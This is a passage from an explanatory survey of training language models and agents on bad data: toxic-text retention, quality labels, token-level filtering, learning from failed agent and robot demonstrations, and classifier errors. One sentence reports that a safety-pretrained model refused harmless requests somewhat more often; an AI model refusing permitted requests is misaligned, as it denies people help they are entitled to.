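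### Whether to keep the bad text

Filtering is the only one of these remedies that removes bad text from training altogether. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) offers an argument for keeping some. In its experiments, models trained on more toxic text were more toxic at first, but they distinguished toxicity from other features more clearly, and later training could remove the toxicity more easily. According to the paper, too much toxic text may reverse this benefit.

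Larger experiments support labelling text that is merely poor. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade documents on five levels and put the grade before each one. A 7.5-billion-parameter model trained with grades on the mathematics and programming documents averaged 48.7% across eight tests, compared with 43.1% for ordinary training. They then discarded the lower grades of the mathematical text and kept the labels on the rest. Training on the top three grades worked better than training on the top two, and the top grade alone worked worst. The top-grade model got worse with long training, which they attribute to overfitting after it had used up its small supply of text.

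Filtering works better than labelling when the aim is to keep a model from acquiring an ability, because a model trained with labels still acquires it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Filtering single tokens reduced this knowledge as much as filtering whole documents did, with less harm to other abilities. It also became more effective as models grew, and the largest models learned medicine 7,000 times more slowly for a given amount of computing.

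Much of the apparent disagreement over filtering comes from a difference in aims. Korbak and colleagues wanted a model that could learn from bad text without producing it, while Rathi and Radford wanted one that had never learned the material.

Developers can also combine the remedies. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) filtered harmful web pages, rewrote some as educational material, turned others into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, and marked harmful passages with a tag. These changes, together with a method that steers the finished model away from the tag, cut the share of successful attacks from 38.8% to 8.4%. The model's scores on standard tests did not fall, although it refused harmless requests somewhat more often. Filtering remains in use. Beam's developers removed sexual content and sensitive personal information before pretraining,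 and also trained the model for safety afterwards (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

### Failed attempts by software agents

Language models also work as agents, which carry out tasks such as repairing a program through a long series of commands. Each attempt runs in closed loop, as a drive does. According to *FailForge* (2026), most training pipelines keep only the attempts that pass an automatic check.

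*Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that copying whole failed attempts makes agents worse, because they learn the wrong actions too. But in the 20 failed attempts that the researchers examined by hand, at most 24% of the steps were mistakes. In their method, a second language model judges each step, and the agent trains only on the steps that model approves. *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning* (2025) criticises two earlier methods for treating every action in a failed attempt as bad. Its method restarts the task from points within the failed attempt to find out which actions were useful.

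*What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) measured how much a model can learn from failures alone. A model with 32 billion parameters solved 16.1% of test tasks after training on 2,500 failed attempts by DeepSeek-V3.2. It solved 20.6% after training on 8,100 successful attempts by the same system, and 15.4% after training on 8,100 successful attempts by Claude Opus 4.6. A model with 8 billion parameters did much worse with the failures, solving 3.5% of tasks compared with 10.5% after training on DeepSeek's successes. Because the failed set was less than a third the size of the successful one, these gaps cannot be attributed to failure alone.

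Changing the stated goal can also turn a failed attempt into a good example. An agent that was supposed to book a train to Lyon but booked one to Lille has demonstrated how to book a train to Lille. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) automates this relabelling with language models. Adding a second judge and accounting for the severity of each failure reduced the share of wrong labels from 5.9% to 2.9%. Relabelling suits tasks with many acceptable goals, but it doesn't help with a drive that ends in a collision, because no acceptable goal matches that outcome.

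### Labelled failures in robotics

Robotics researchers have worked with failed demonstrations for longer. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes a 2016 method by Shiarlis and colleagues that extends inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations and then trains a policy on it. The ordinary version trains a policy to match the average features of successful demonstrations, such as speed or distance from obstacles. Shiarlis and colleagues added a term that favours policies whose average features differ greatly from those of failed demonstrations. Their procedure concentrates first on matching the successes, then on avoiding the failures.

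The order matters because avoidance alone has no natural stopping point. Suppose a good driver passes the parked car at 0.4 m and a bad one at 0.1 m, and a policy chooses the gap m that minimises

(m − 0.4)² − w · (m − 0.1)²

With w = 0.5 the best gap is 0.7 metres. With w = 1 the loss keeps falling as m grows, so the policy would swing wider and wider. The unlikelihood term does not have this problem, because it reaches zero once the unwanted word has zero probability.

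A more recent method, presented in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (2025), faces the same difficulty. It trains a policy from fixed sets of expert and undesirable demonstrations, with no further practice in the environment. According to the paper, terms for avoiding bad demonstrations can make the objective non-convex, so training may settle on a solution that is not the best one. In experiments on standard imitation tasks, the method outperformed earlier ones when the data included undesirable demonstrations.

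### A rule, a set of labels or a classifier

The remedies differ in the information they need and in what happens when it is wrong:

| Remedy | What it needs | Effect of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on repetition | A written rule | Discourages repetition that people would consider normal |
| Learning from failed demonstrations | A label for each attempt | Can treat the good steps of a failure as bad |
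| Filtering | A classifier | Loses harmless text or keeps harmful text |
| Masking | A classifier for each sentence or token | Teaches less from harmless text |
| Unlikelihood on flagged text | An accurate classifier for each sentence or token | Teaches the model to avoid harmless text |
| Labelling | A classifier, and a marker when the model is in use | Associates the marker with the wrong text |

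Written rules take the least work to apply, but developers can write them only for faults they can define. Labels on whole attempts are easy to collect when a task has a clear outcome, such as a crash. For everything else, developers depend on a classifier, which can measure the wrong thing.

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) compared common filters on the same text. One quality filter removed 45% of all sentences but kept 69.3% of those that other filters flagged as harmful, whereas removing 45% at random would have kept only 55% of them. A second quality filter removed 15% of sentences and kept 93.5% of the harmful ones, so it also did worse than chance at removing them. Even filters designed for the same purpose disagreed, with two widely used toxicity classifiers overlapping by only 77%.

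Labels can also cause subtler problems. In the study by Cui and colleagues, the highest quality marker often did not give the best results. On one programming test, asking for top-quality code led the model to import outside software that the test did not provide. Very little of the training code had the top grade, and that code had a narrow style, so the model learned to associate the marker with the style as well as with quality. Random labelling errors may be less serious. Rathi and Radford found that filtering could still work with noisy labels when pretraining used enough computing power.

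None of these studies involved driving, but labelling could suit simulated traffic, where removing every violation makes the drivers unrealistic. A developer could label the recorded drivers who broke a rule, train on all the drivers, and then ask for the rule-breaking label in 1.26% of cases, the human violation rate in TrafficSim's data.
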